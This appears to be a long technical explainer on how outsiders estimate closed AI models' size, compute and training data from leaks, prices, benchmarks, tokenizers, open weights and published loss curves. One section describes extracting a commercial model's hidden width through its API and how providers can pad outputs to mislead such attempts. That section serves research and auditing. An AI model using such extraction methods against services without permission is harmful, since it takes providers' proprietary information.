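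Other work has since used estimates based on the leak. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million and the price of buying the hardware at $800 million. Dividing that $800 million by $32,000 per chip, a price that includes each chip's share of the servers and network, gives 25,000 chips. This probably isn't independent evidence for the leaked chip count, because Cottier and colleagues drew on Epoch AI's database, which probably led them back to the leaked number.

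In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) uses Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4's compute and duration to calculate how many runs of that size a data center could complete in a month. If GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP rather than the estimated 2.1 × 10^25, the result would fall from 20 runs a month to 14.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since reposted a statement that GPT-4 finished training on August 8, 2022, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026). A run of 90 to 100 days would then have started between April 30 and May 10. If OpenAI also confirmed the start date, outsiders could check the length of the run without relying on the leak, but the leak would still be their only source for the number of chips.

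## Closed models: estimating size from prices, speed and outputs

GPT-4's parameter count became public through a leak. Most closed models' counts have not leaked, so outsiders estimate them from the test scores, prices, speed and output text that customers can observe. Researchers can check most of these methods on open-weight models, whose sizes are known. An estimate can be used as N in the equations only if it is for active parameters, and several of the methods estimate total parameters instead.

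### Benchmark scores

OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets customers' software send text to a model and receive its output. It offered four versions, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without giving their sizes. But the GPT-3 paper included benchmark scores for eight sizes of the model. In 2021 Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI ran the four versions on some of the same benchmarks and compared the scores. Davinci scored 78.1 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, close to the 78.9 percent reported for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Curie most closely matched the 6.7-billion-parameter model, Babbage the 1.3-billion and Ada the 350-million. Gao called these matches suggestive but not ironclad evidence of the versions' sizes.

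The matching worked because all the models came from one developer, which had presumably trained them in much the same way. Epoch AI infers a closed model's compute from its scores using S-shaped curves, one per benchmark, based on models from different developers. It checks the estimates by holding out some of the results. It has also used scores more loosely, to search leaderboards for models that might have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

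Curves like these go out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. The estimate is very rough, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. At the central rate, a model released two years after the curve's data could match an old score with a thirty-sixth of the compute. The curve would then overstate the model's compute 36-fold, and a size calculated from that compute using N = √(C/6r) would be six times too large.

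Epoch AI's remedy is to fit only models of similar efficiency, which for the leading models of 2024 meant those at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. That helps, but a closed model's efficiency is secret, as is its compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the problem worse because the small model's scores partly reflect the larger model's training.

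### Prices and serving speed

To generate a token, chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory and do about 2 FLOP with each. A larger model is therefore slower or more expensive to run, and customers can see both the speed and the price. Erdil (2024) used speed and price to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Epoch AI article *Frontier language models have become much smaller*.

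| Model | Output tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55 at most | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 |

Erdil used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to calculate how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at an assumed $3 an hour, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it at different speeds. Serving more than 100 tokens per second comfortably required a much smaller model than GPT-4. After allowing for a markup, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion. Erdil gave the total as around 200 billion and said it could easily be off by a factor of two. Erdil guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o and its speed held up well on long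 inputs. Neither developer has published the true size, so the factor of two is Erdil's judgment rather than a measured error.

The weakest assumptions are the markup and the batch size. A server processes requests in batches so that it can read the parameters once for the whole batch. Suppose eight H200s, costing $24 an hour in total, run one copy of a model and give each user 100 tokens per second. With 16 users, the server produces 5.76 million tokens an hour at $4.17 per million. With 64 users at the same speed, the cost falls to $1.04 per million. If the developer charges $10 per million, its markup is 2.4-fold with 16 users and 9.6-fold with 64, but customers see the same price. Speed provides a partial check because a larger batch usually slows every user down, but a developer can regain speed by spreading the model over more chips.

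Scaling GPT-4 down also assumes that GPT-4o kept GPT-4's ratio of active to total parameters. GPT-4o would then have had about 35 billion active parameters, an eighth of the 280 billion in the GPT-4 leak. DeepSeek-V3, released the same month as Erdil's article, has 37 billion active parameters and 671 billion in total. The two models would need nearly the same arithmetic for each token, so a busy provider might be able to offer similar speed and prices with three times the total parameters Erdil estimated.

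Price comparisons become outdated even faster than benchmark curves. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Smaller models presumably account for part of that drop, but cheaper computing and competition also contribute. Someone who estimated a 2026 model's size from 2024 prices would therefore probably guess too low, whereas an old benchmark curve would lead them to guess too high.

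### Output scores and internal width

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. In the last step, the model multiplies the list by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the model calculates all the scores from a few thousand numbers, they contain far less information than 100,000 independent numbers would.

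In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, the matrix consists of two fixed lists, say (1, 0, 2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1, −1, 2). If the two internal numbers are 2 and 5, the scores are twice the first list plus five times the second, or (2, 5, 9, −3, 16). Every other output is also a mixture of the same two lists. An observer who collects many outputs will find that any two that aren't multiples of each other are enough to build all the rest, and can conclude that the width is 2. With a real model, the observer keeps collecting until new outputs are just mixtures of earlier ones. Rounding errors mean the mixtures are never exact, so researchers look for a sharp drop in how much each additional direction contributes.

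Two groups published this idea independently in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested it on six open models and got within one of the listed width for five of them. They got 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, which they found effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they also applied the method to five of its commercial models, and OpenAI confirmed all five results were exactly right. They published widths of 1,024 for Ada, 2,048 for Babbage and 1,536 for a later model, babbage-002, but withheld those of two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. The GPT-3 paper lists widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for its 350-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter models, so Gao's benchmark matches for Ada and Babbage look correct.

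The other group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider than it is. The guess is sensible, but the need for it shows that a measurement on a commercial service can be less clean than one on a downloaded model.

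Going from width to size requires another equation. In the standard design, the attention part of each layer has four square matrices, which hold 4 × width² parameters. The rest of the layer expands the list to four times its length and shrinks it back, using two matrices with 4 × width² parameters each. Leaving out the embeddings, that gives

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

A width of 4,096 therefore means about 200 million parameters per layer. A model of that width has 3.2 billion parameters with 16 layers, 6.4 billion with 32 and 12.9 billion with 64. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that width alone doesn't determine a model's size. They guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width are about that size and unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse.

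For mixture-of-experts models, the width and number of layers together don't determine the total parameter count. The formula gives 406 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 61 layers and a width of 7,168, it gives 37.6 billion, which happens to be close to the active count but is about one-eighteenth of the total. The remaining parameters are in the extra experts, which add parameters to a layer without increasing its width.

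OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues also described how a provider could mislead anyone who still tried it by padding the final layer with small amounts of noise, and they used this to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. Finlayson and colleagues preferred that providers leave the access in place, because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model.

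The restrictions made measurement harder but not impossible. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the width of models using only the probability of each token they produced. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimates were off by 23 percent on average, and four were exact. Size scales with the square of the width, so a width estimate that is 23 percent too high makes the size estimate about 50 percent too high.

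They estimated the number of layers from response times. When a prompt is very long, the wait for the first token grows roughly in proportion to layers × width × the square of the prompt's length, so an outsider who knows the width can solve for the number of layers. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the resulting size estimates were off by about 53 percent on average when they used the true width, and 65 percent when they used their own estimate of it.

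This is a fairly impressive result from so little access, but it may not apply to commercial models. The researchers calibrated the timing on a serving system they controlled, and even there Qwen 3.5 models took a different amount of time from other models of the same dimensions. They didn't test the method on varied serving setups, and a commercial provider's chips and software are unknown. The width estimate typically took 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million.

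### Memorized text and obscure facts

The number of parameters also limits how much a model can memorize. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested models on 37 texts that almost every developer's training data should include, such as *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 words and asked for the next word, using 100 fragments of each length from every text. Nikolić phrased each request five ways and counted a fragment as correct if any of the five answers was right. The test also included four obscure texts to separate memorization from general skill at predicting words.

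This produced 444 accuracy figures per model. Nikolić reduced them to a single score z, the weighted combination that best separates the models from each other, and fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models:

size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

Each additional point of z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The curve has an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. The evidence is thinner for large models because the top of the curve depends on one pretraining run. Both 405-billion-parameter models in the set are versions of Llama 3.1 405B with different post-training, and the next largest model has 124 billion parameters.

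For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on total parameters. The bound is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target beats consistently across the texts, whichever is higher. Nikolić reports that the bound was between 11 and 86 percent of the true total for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models. The lowest percentage is for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters and a bound of 111 billion. The highest is for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has a bound of 151 billion. Nikolić lists its size as 176 billion, which is 8 × 22 billion, but the model is a version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters. The bound is therefore slightly too high, and the curve's estimate before halving, 302 billion, is more than twice the true size. This counts against Nikolić's argument that a mixture-of-experts model can't memorize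 more than a dense model with the same total.

Among 21 closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest lower bound, 433 billion parameters. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all got 111 billion, which Nikolić interprets as a sign that OpenAI has stopped increasing the size of its models. This assumes that models with equal lower bounds are equal in size, but they need not be, as MiMo-V2-Pro shows with the same lower bound of 111 billion. The method doesn't give an upper bound or the number of active parameters. It also requires turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning, which excluded OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro, and it would underestimate the size of a model trained not to recite books.

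The method assumes that all developers repeated the popular texts about equally often in training. Nikolić supports this by showing that ranking the texts by how easily a model completes them gives largely the same order for every model. But the order would also be the same if one developer had repeated all 37 texts twice as often as another, and the first developer's models would then look larger than they are.

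Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated model size from accuracy on 1,400 factual questions, later cut to 1,311. Many covered obscure facts, such as the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it must have stored them to answer correctly. Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The size estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.48, and the 90 percent interval was a factor of 3.2 either way. For mixture-of-experts models, accuracy followed total parameters more closely than active ones.

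A curve based on obscure facts should stay usable for longer than one based on ordinary benchmarks, because Li found no statistically significant improvement over time at a given size among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026. However, the size estimates are sensitive to small changes in behavior. Scores rise by 16 points per tenfold increase in size, so a model that loses 10 percentage points by declining to answer questions it could have got right will look about four times smaller. Li's estimate for Claude Opus fell from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

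### Combining the estimates

GPT-4o is a good test of whether several methods do better than one. Erdil estimated 200 billion total parameters, with a range of 100 billion to 400 billion. Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion. Li reports that GPT-4o answered 65.4 percent of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 390 billion on Li's curve, with a range of 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. All three results are consistent with any size from 120 billion to 400 billion.

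If Erdil's factor of two were also a 90 percent interval and the errors were independent, averaging Erdil's and Li's estimates would give about 240 billion parameters, within a factor of 1.8. That range is only a little narrower than Erdil's alone because Li's estimate is less precise and so adds little, as with utilization and parameter counts in the 6ND example.

The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. Erdil scaled down from GPT-4's leaked size, so any mistake in the leak carries over to that estimate. Li and Nikolić both calibrated on open-weight models and assumed that closed models memorize about as much per parameter. If that assumption fails for a closed model, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction, even if they agree. For example, Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but Li's method put it at 18 billion and Nikolić's curve at 37 billion.

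For some closed models, they don't agree:

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's curve, before halving | Li's estimate | Li's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 563 billion | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion |
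| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |

The two curves give sizes within a factor of two of each other for the Claude models, but their estimates differ sevenfold for GPT-5.4 and 18-fold for GPT-4.1. These gaps don't contradict Nikolić's lower bounds. But Nikolić's curve underestimated the 16 open mixture-of-experts models by fivefold at worst, so an 18-fold underestimate would be far larger than any in the tests. Li's estimate may be too high, since only two of the open models used to fit that curve have more than a trillion parameters. Or OpenAI's post-training may have made its models worse at reciting books without affecting their recall of facts. Averaging the two figures for GPT-4.1 would hide this disagreement and give a size that neither method supports.

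Calculating training compute with 6ND requires the number of active parameters, which remains uncertain even with a good estimate of the total. The leaked figures for GPT-4 imply about 6 total parameters for each active one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33. If GPT-4o is a mixture-of-experts model with 240 billion parameters, those ratios give between 7 billion and 37 billion active parameters. The compute estimate would therefore vary by a factor of five, even if the number of training tokens were known exactly.

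## gpt-oss: combining open weights with one compute figure

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can count their parameters instead of estimating them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also gives one training compute figure for the larger model, 2.1 million H100-hours. It describes the amount of training text only as "trillions of tokens."

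### What the weights settle

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Width | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Total parameters | 116.83 billion | 20.91 billion |
| Active parameters | 5.13 billion | 3.61 billion |

An outsider can calculate the active parameter count of gpt-oss-120b from its other figures. The expert layers hold 114.71 billion parameters. Dividing by 4,608 experts (36 layers × 128 experts) gives 24.9 million each, the size of three 2,880 by 2,880 matrices. The four active experts in each layer hold about 3.58 billion parameters across all 36 layers. Attention adds 0.96 billion and the output matrix 0.58 billion, for a total of about 5.1 billion. OpenAI's active count leaves out the input embeddings, which makes it suitable for estimating training compute with 6ND.

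Readers can check the total parameter count without relying on OpenAI's figure. Nvidia's *GPT OSS 120B*, a page of tested commands for its training software, lists 116,829,156,672 parameters in the converted files.

The release also specifies the tokenizer, o200k_harmony, which has 201,088 tokens, and the number format of the finished model. The experts' parameters are in MXFP4, which takes 4.25 bits per parameter because each number takes 4 bits and every 32 numbers share a scale factor. But OpenAI introduced this format during post-training, and H100s can't do 4-bit arithmetic any faster than 8-bit, so the files don't show whether OpenAI pretrained the model in BF16 or FP8.

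A rival can copy the architecture exactly, including unusual details such as a learned term that lets the model attend to no token. The files don't contain the rest of the training recipe.

### From GPU-hours to tokens

The GPU-hours come to 7.56 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At the H100's BF16 peak, the chips would have done 7.48 × 10^24 operations in that time. Dividing that by 6 × 5.13 billion gives 243 trillion tokens at perfect utilization, 73 trillion at 30 percent, and 24 trillion at 10 percent.

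An early outside estimate, based on 40 percent utilization, was 94 trillion training tokens for BF16 or 188 trillion for FP8. Those totals would be roughly three and six times the 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Nvidia has since timed the same architecture on its own chips, so an outsider can skip utilization and multiply chip-seconds by tokens per second. Nvidia's *Performance Summary* and Nvidia's *Performance* cover two different training programs, and the page of tested commands adds a slower run. All three used 64 H100s and BF16:

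| Nvidia's run | Tokens per second per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Tokens in 2.1 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program, evenly loaded experts | 7,626 | 23% | 58 trillion |
| Second program, evenly loaded experts | 5,810 | 16% | 44 trillion |
| Second program, router chooses freely | 1,966 | 6% | 15 trillion |

These speeds make the early estimate look too high. To process 94 trillion tokens in the reported hours, each chip would have had to handle about 12,400 tokens per second, 1.6 times Nvidia's best result. For 188 trillion, it would have needed 3.3 times Nvidia's best. But OpenAI wrote its own low-level programs for the model, and FP8 would have helped, so 94 trillion isn't impossible.

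Nvidia's faster runs are optimistic because Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. In a real run, some experts get more tokens than others, and the chips that hold the experts with fewer tokens wait. The slowest run did not force an even spread, but it lasted only 100 steps from a random start, so the router had little chance to learn one. Nvidia ran it to check that the software worked. OpenAI's speed was probably between those of the slowest and fastest of these runs, which would put the total between 15 trillion and 58 trillion tokens if all the hours went to pretraining.

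Experts are hard to run efficiently even when tokens are spread evenly among them. For every 8,192 tokens in a batch, each expert in gpt-oss-120b receives 256 on average, whereas a dense layer would send all 8,192 through the same matrices. The chip therefore does less arithmetic for each parameter it reads from memory. With the first of the two programs, Nvidia reached 39 percent of peak on the dense Llama 3 70B and 23 percent on gpt-oss-120b.

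Despite this uncertainty, OpenAI almost certainly trained gpt-oss-120b on far more text per active parameter than DeepSeek used for V3. Even 15 trillion tokens would be about 2,900 per active parameter, a higher ratio than for any model in the earlier comparison. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400, OpenAI would have used only 2 trillion tokens, and utilization would have been below 1 percent.

Utilization mostly cancels out when the smaller model is compared with the larger one. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b needed "almost 10x fewer" hours than gpt-oss-120b. It has 70 percent as many active parameters, so with the same number of tokens and the same utilization it would have needed 70 percent of the hours. It needed only slightly more than 10 percent, which suggests that it was trained on about a seventh as many tokens. With Nvidia's measured speeds for both models, the fraction is closer to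 a sixth. OpenAI describes the training data for the two models together and doesn't mention this difference.

### Hours that may include reinforcement learning

The 2.1 million hours may include post-training. OpenAI gives the figure in the model card's pretraining section, just before the section on post-training, so pretraining alone is the more natural reading. But the sentence refers to "the training run", which could mean both. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, post-training included a "high-compute" stage of reinforcement learning, similar to the one for its closed model o4-mini.

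If the total does include that stage, the token estimate depends on two unknowns:

| Share of hours spent on pretraining | Tokens at 10% utilization | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 trillion | 49 trillion | 73 trillion |
| 75% | 18 trillion | 36 trillion | 55 trillion |
| 50% | 12 trillion | 24 trillion | 36 trillion |

With an estimate of 24 trillion tokens, the published figures fit either an inefficient run whose total hours include no reinforcement learning or a run twice as efficient in which reinforcement learning took half the hours.

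Some developers publish the breakdown that would settle this. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller run, reports about 235,000 A100-hours for pretraining, 12,000 for mid-training, 2,000 for long-context training and 4,000 for post-training. It also reports 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP for post-training, which is 8 percent of the A100's peak over those hours. The whole pipeline averaged about 20 percent. An hour of post-training therefore did less than half as much arithmetic as an average hour of the pipeline, so converting post-training hours into tokens at the pretraining rate would give a wrong answer even if both stages used the same FLOP per token. Post-training took under 2 percent of the hours in that project, but this share is a poor guide to a model with a high-compute reinforcement learning stage.

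Training on long documents could also have used up hours. Half of the layers in gpt-oss-120b compare each token with all earlier ones, and the other half look back only 128 tokens. These dimensions imply that attention adds about 6 percent to the 6ND operation count at a context of 4,096 tokens, but almost 190 percent at the model's full context of 131,072. OpenAI hasn't said how many tokens it trained on at each context length.

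### Inferring a data mixture from a tokenizer

The tokenizer gives outsiders some evidence about the training data, which compute hours and parameter counts can't provide, even combined. Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token. The finished tokenizer lists these merges in order, so it preserves a ranking of what was common in that text. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests the text contained a lot of code.

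Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this ranking into a calculation. Here is a simplified version with invented counts per thousand characters:

| Pair | In English text | In code |
|---|---|---|
| "i" then "n" | 24 | 20 |
| Two spaces | 2 | 32 |
| "t" then "h" | 20 | 5 |

Suppose the tokenizer merged the pairs in that order, and let x be the share of code. Two spaces came before "th", so

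2(1 − x) + 32x ≥ 20(1 − x) + 5x

which means x is at least 40 percent. "In" came before two spaces, so

24(1 − x) + 20x ≥ 2(1 − x) + 32x

which means x is at most 65 percent. A real tokenizer gives thousands of merges, each of which has to beat every competing pair. Hayase and colleagues recount the pairs after every merge. Because their sample text isn't the developer's text, no mixture satisfies every inequality, so they choose the one that violates them least.

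They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error in each share was about 0.02 percentage points for five natural languages, 0.06 points for five programming languages, and 1.3 points for five kinds of English-language source, such as books and web pages, whose vocabularies largely overlap. Random guesses were off by about 20 points.

Those tests used samples from the same collections as the tokenizers' training text. When the researchers estimated pair counts from Wikipedia for tokenizers trained on web pages, the typical error for ten languages rose about a hundredfold, to 1.7 points. Outsiders don't have a commercial developer's text, so errors of a few points are more realistic than a few hundredths of a point.

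Hayase and colleagues inferred that 39 percent of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English text, compared with 3 percent for GPT-3.5's. They estimated that 63 percent of the GPT-3.5 tokenizer's data was code. An error of a few percentage points wouldn't erase differences this large.

It is harder to know whether a developer trains its tokenizer and its model on the same mixture. Meta's original Llama is a useful test case because Meta published its pretraining mixture, which was 4.5 percent books and 82 percent text from two web collections. From the tokenizer, Hayase and colleagues inferred 23 percent books and 11 percent web text. They suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text, with more books. If so, their estimate may be accurate for the tokenizer's training data even though it is far off for the model's.

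gpt-oss has the same problem. Its tokenizer extends GPT-4o's with extra tokens for marking up conversations, so the estimate of 39 percent non-English text covers the ordinary tokens in both. But OpenAI describes the gpt-oss training text as mostly English, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. A tokenizer that OpenAI built for an earlier, more multilingual model is weak evidence about that mixture.

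### Unusual tokens and their traces

Open weights make it possible to look for signs that the model itself encountered a token. Each token has a row of 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss's embedding table. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, calculated the norm (vector length) of every row. The non-English tokens with the largest norms included Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, along with some words in Abkhaz and Armenian.

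Finke then asked five OpenAI models to translate about 50 of the Chinese phrases and name their language, four times each. A model can't learn what a token means if the token never appears in its training text, so a correct translation suggests that it did appear. GPT-5 answered correctly every time for 18 of the 49 listed phrases and failed every time for 19. For gpt-oss-120b, the numbers were 10 and 26. Claude 4, the control, always translated them correctly.

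This is good evidence that particular strings appeared somewhere in the training text, which is usually hard to establish for a commercial model. It doesn't show that OpenAI collected the websites. Finke found that the models did better on phrases with more GitHub search hits (correlation 0.45). The phrases appear there in spam and in lists of terms to block, but Finke notes that those with more hits may simply be more common across the whole internet.

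A reader objected in a comment on the article that the length of an embedding row depends on many factors, and that Finke would need controlled experiments to rely on it. That is fair, but Finke used the lengths mainly to choose which phrases to test, and the translations are separate evidence.

The objection matters more for another of Finke's ideas, which is to estimate the number of training steps from tokens that never appeared. Many optimizers shrink every parameter slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay. If nothing else changes a row, then

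final length = starting length × (1 − learning rate × decay strength)^steps

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, a row would shrink to about 5 percent of its starting length after 100,000 steps. Multiplying the steps by the batch size would give the token count that OpenAI withheld.

The commenter pointed out that the idea fails if the model uses one table for both input and output, because the output calculation changes every row. gpt-oss uses two tables, since one table of 201,088 tokens by 2,880 numbers holds 0.58 billion parameters and OpenAI lists 1.16 billion for input and output together. But to find one missing figure, the calculation needs four others that OpenAI hasn't published: the learning rate, the decay strength, the starting length and the batch size.

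### Finding substitute training data

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find text that would have the same effect in training as a developer's secret fine-tuning data. Their method needs the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. For each document in a public collection, they calculated the direction in which training on it would move the weights. They then picked a set of documents that together would move the earlier weights toward the later ones.

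In the main test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to sort news articles into four topics, then chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages as substitutes for the training data and used the fine-tuned model to label them. A model trained on these passages reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for the real data. The gap between the chosen passages and the real data was wider on harder tasks. With 14 categories, accuracy was 60 percent with the chosen passages and 88 percent with the real data.

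The substitutes were useful even though they didn't closely resemble the original text. Their measured distance from it was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In a second experiment, with Llama 3.2 models and ordinary web text, the two distances were almost identical, although training on the chosen text worked clearly better.

Nobody can apply this method directly to gpt-oss, because OpenAI released only the finished models and not the weights from before post-training. OpenAI also pretrained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, whereas Morris and colleagues approximated fine-tuning sets of 10,000 short examples, or at most 640,000 tokens. They didn't try to recover pretraining data, and they note that a model may lack the capacity to memorize all of it.

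A rival might benefit more from a usable substitute for the original documents than from a list of them. The result supports the view that part of a recipe can be recovered from weights, at least when a developer releases both versions of a model and the fine-tuning task is simple.

### From gpt-oss to OpenAI's closed models

The shared tokenizer is the firmest link between gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so anyone can compare the gpt-oss token list with GPT-4o's. GPT-5's behavior suggests that it shares the tokenizer too. When Finke asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". A model that received the word as ordinary letters could have copied it, so the mistake suggests that GPT-5 received a single, rarely seen token, as a model with the gpt-oss tokenizer would.

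Shared training data is much harder to establish. GPT-5 never correctly translated 19 of the Chinese phrases, and gpt-oss-120b also failed every time on 15 of them. OpenAI may have trained both models on much of the same text, but any two models trained on large samples of the web would tend to translate common phrases correctly and fail on rare ones, so either could explain the overlap. A comparison with another developer's model would help, but Claude 4 passed every test.

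Outsiders know about shared methods mostly from OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI says it reused GPT-4o's filters for removing hazardous biological and other weapons-related text, and post-trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3. Neither statement includes the settings or the data. It would be even riskier to infer from gpt-oss-120b's similar benchmark scores that o4-mini also has about 5 billion active parameters, because score-based size estimates assume that models are equally efficient.

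### Auditing with the same methods

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and people have good reasons to study such models besides copying them. Nvidia's *gpt-oss-120b* catalog page lists the collection of the training data as "Undisclosed", so a rights holder or a speaker of a minority language has few ways to find out what the data contains other than studying the model.

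Hayase and colleagues propose using tokenizers to audit training data for copyright problems and underrepresented languages. They inferred that books made up between 7 and 26 percent of the training data for each tokenizer they studied. A copyright owner could treat that as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of infringement, because the method only estimates the share of a whole category. The sample text for books also included Project Gutenberg, whose works are mostly out of copyright.

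Auditors also look for contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data and inflate a model's scores. Finke's method is of little use here because it works only on single-token strings, and exam questions are far longer. The method of Morris and colleagues is more promising. When they mixed real fine-tuning examples into the public collection, the set the method chose came closer to the original as the share of real examples rose. An auditor with both versions of a model could add a benchmark's questions to a large collection and see whether the method selects them unusually often.

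## OpenAI and Claude in late 2026: loss curves and a limit on compute

Before November 2026, outsiders had to judge a closed model's pretraining mostly from the finished product. Then, within two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops Claude, each published the pretraining losses of their models. Anthropic also disclosed an upper limit on the compute used for most of its 2026 models. Neither company gave parameter or token counts.

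### The two loss charts

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was a lead author of the 2020 paper that derived 6ND.

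To measure loss, a developer runs the model on text it hasn't seen and records the probability it gave each actual next token. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 40 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to a probability of 47 percent.

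机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account, lists many of the values in the charts. It also gives capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
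| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
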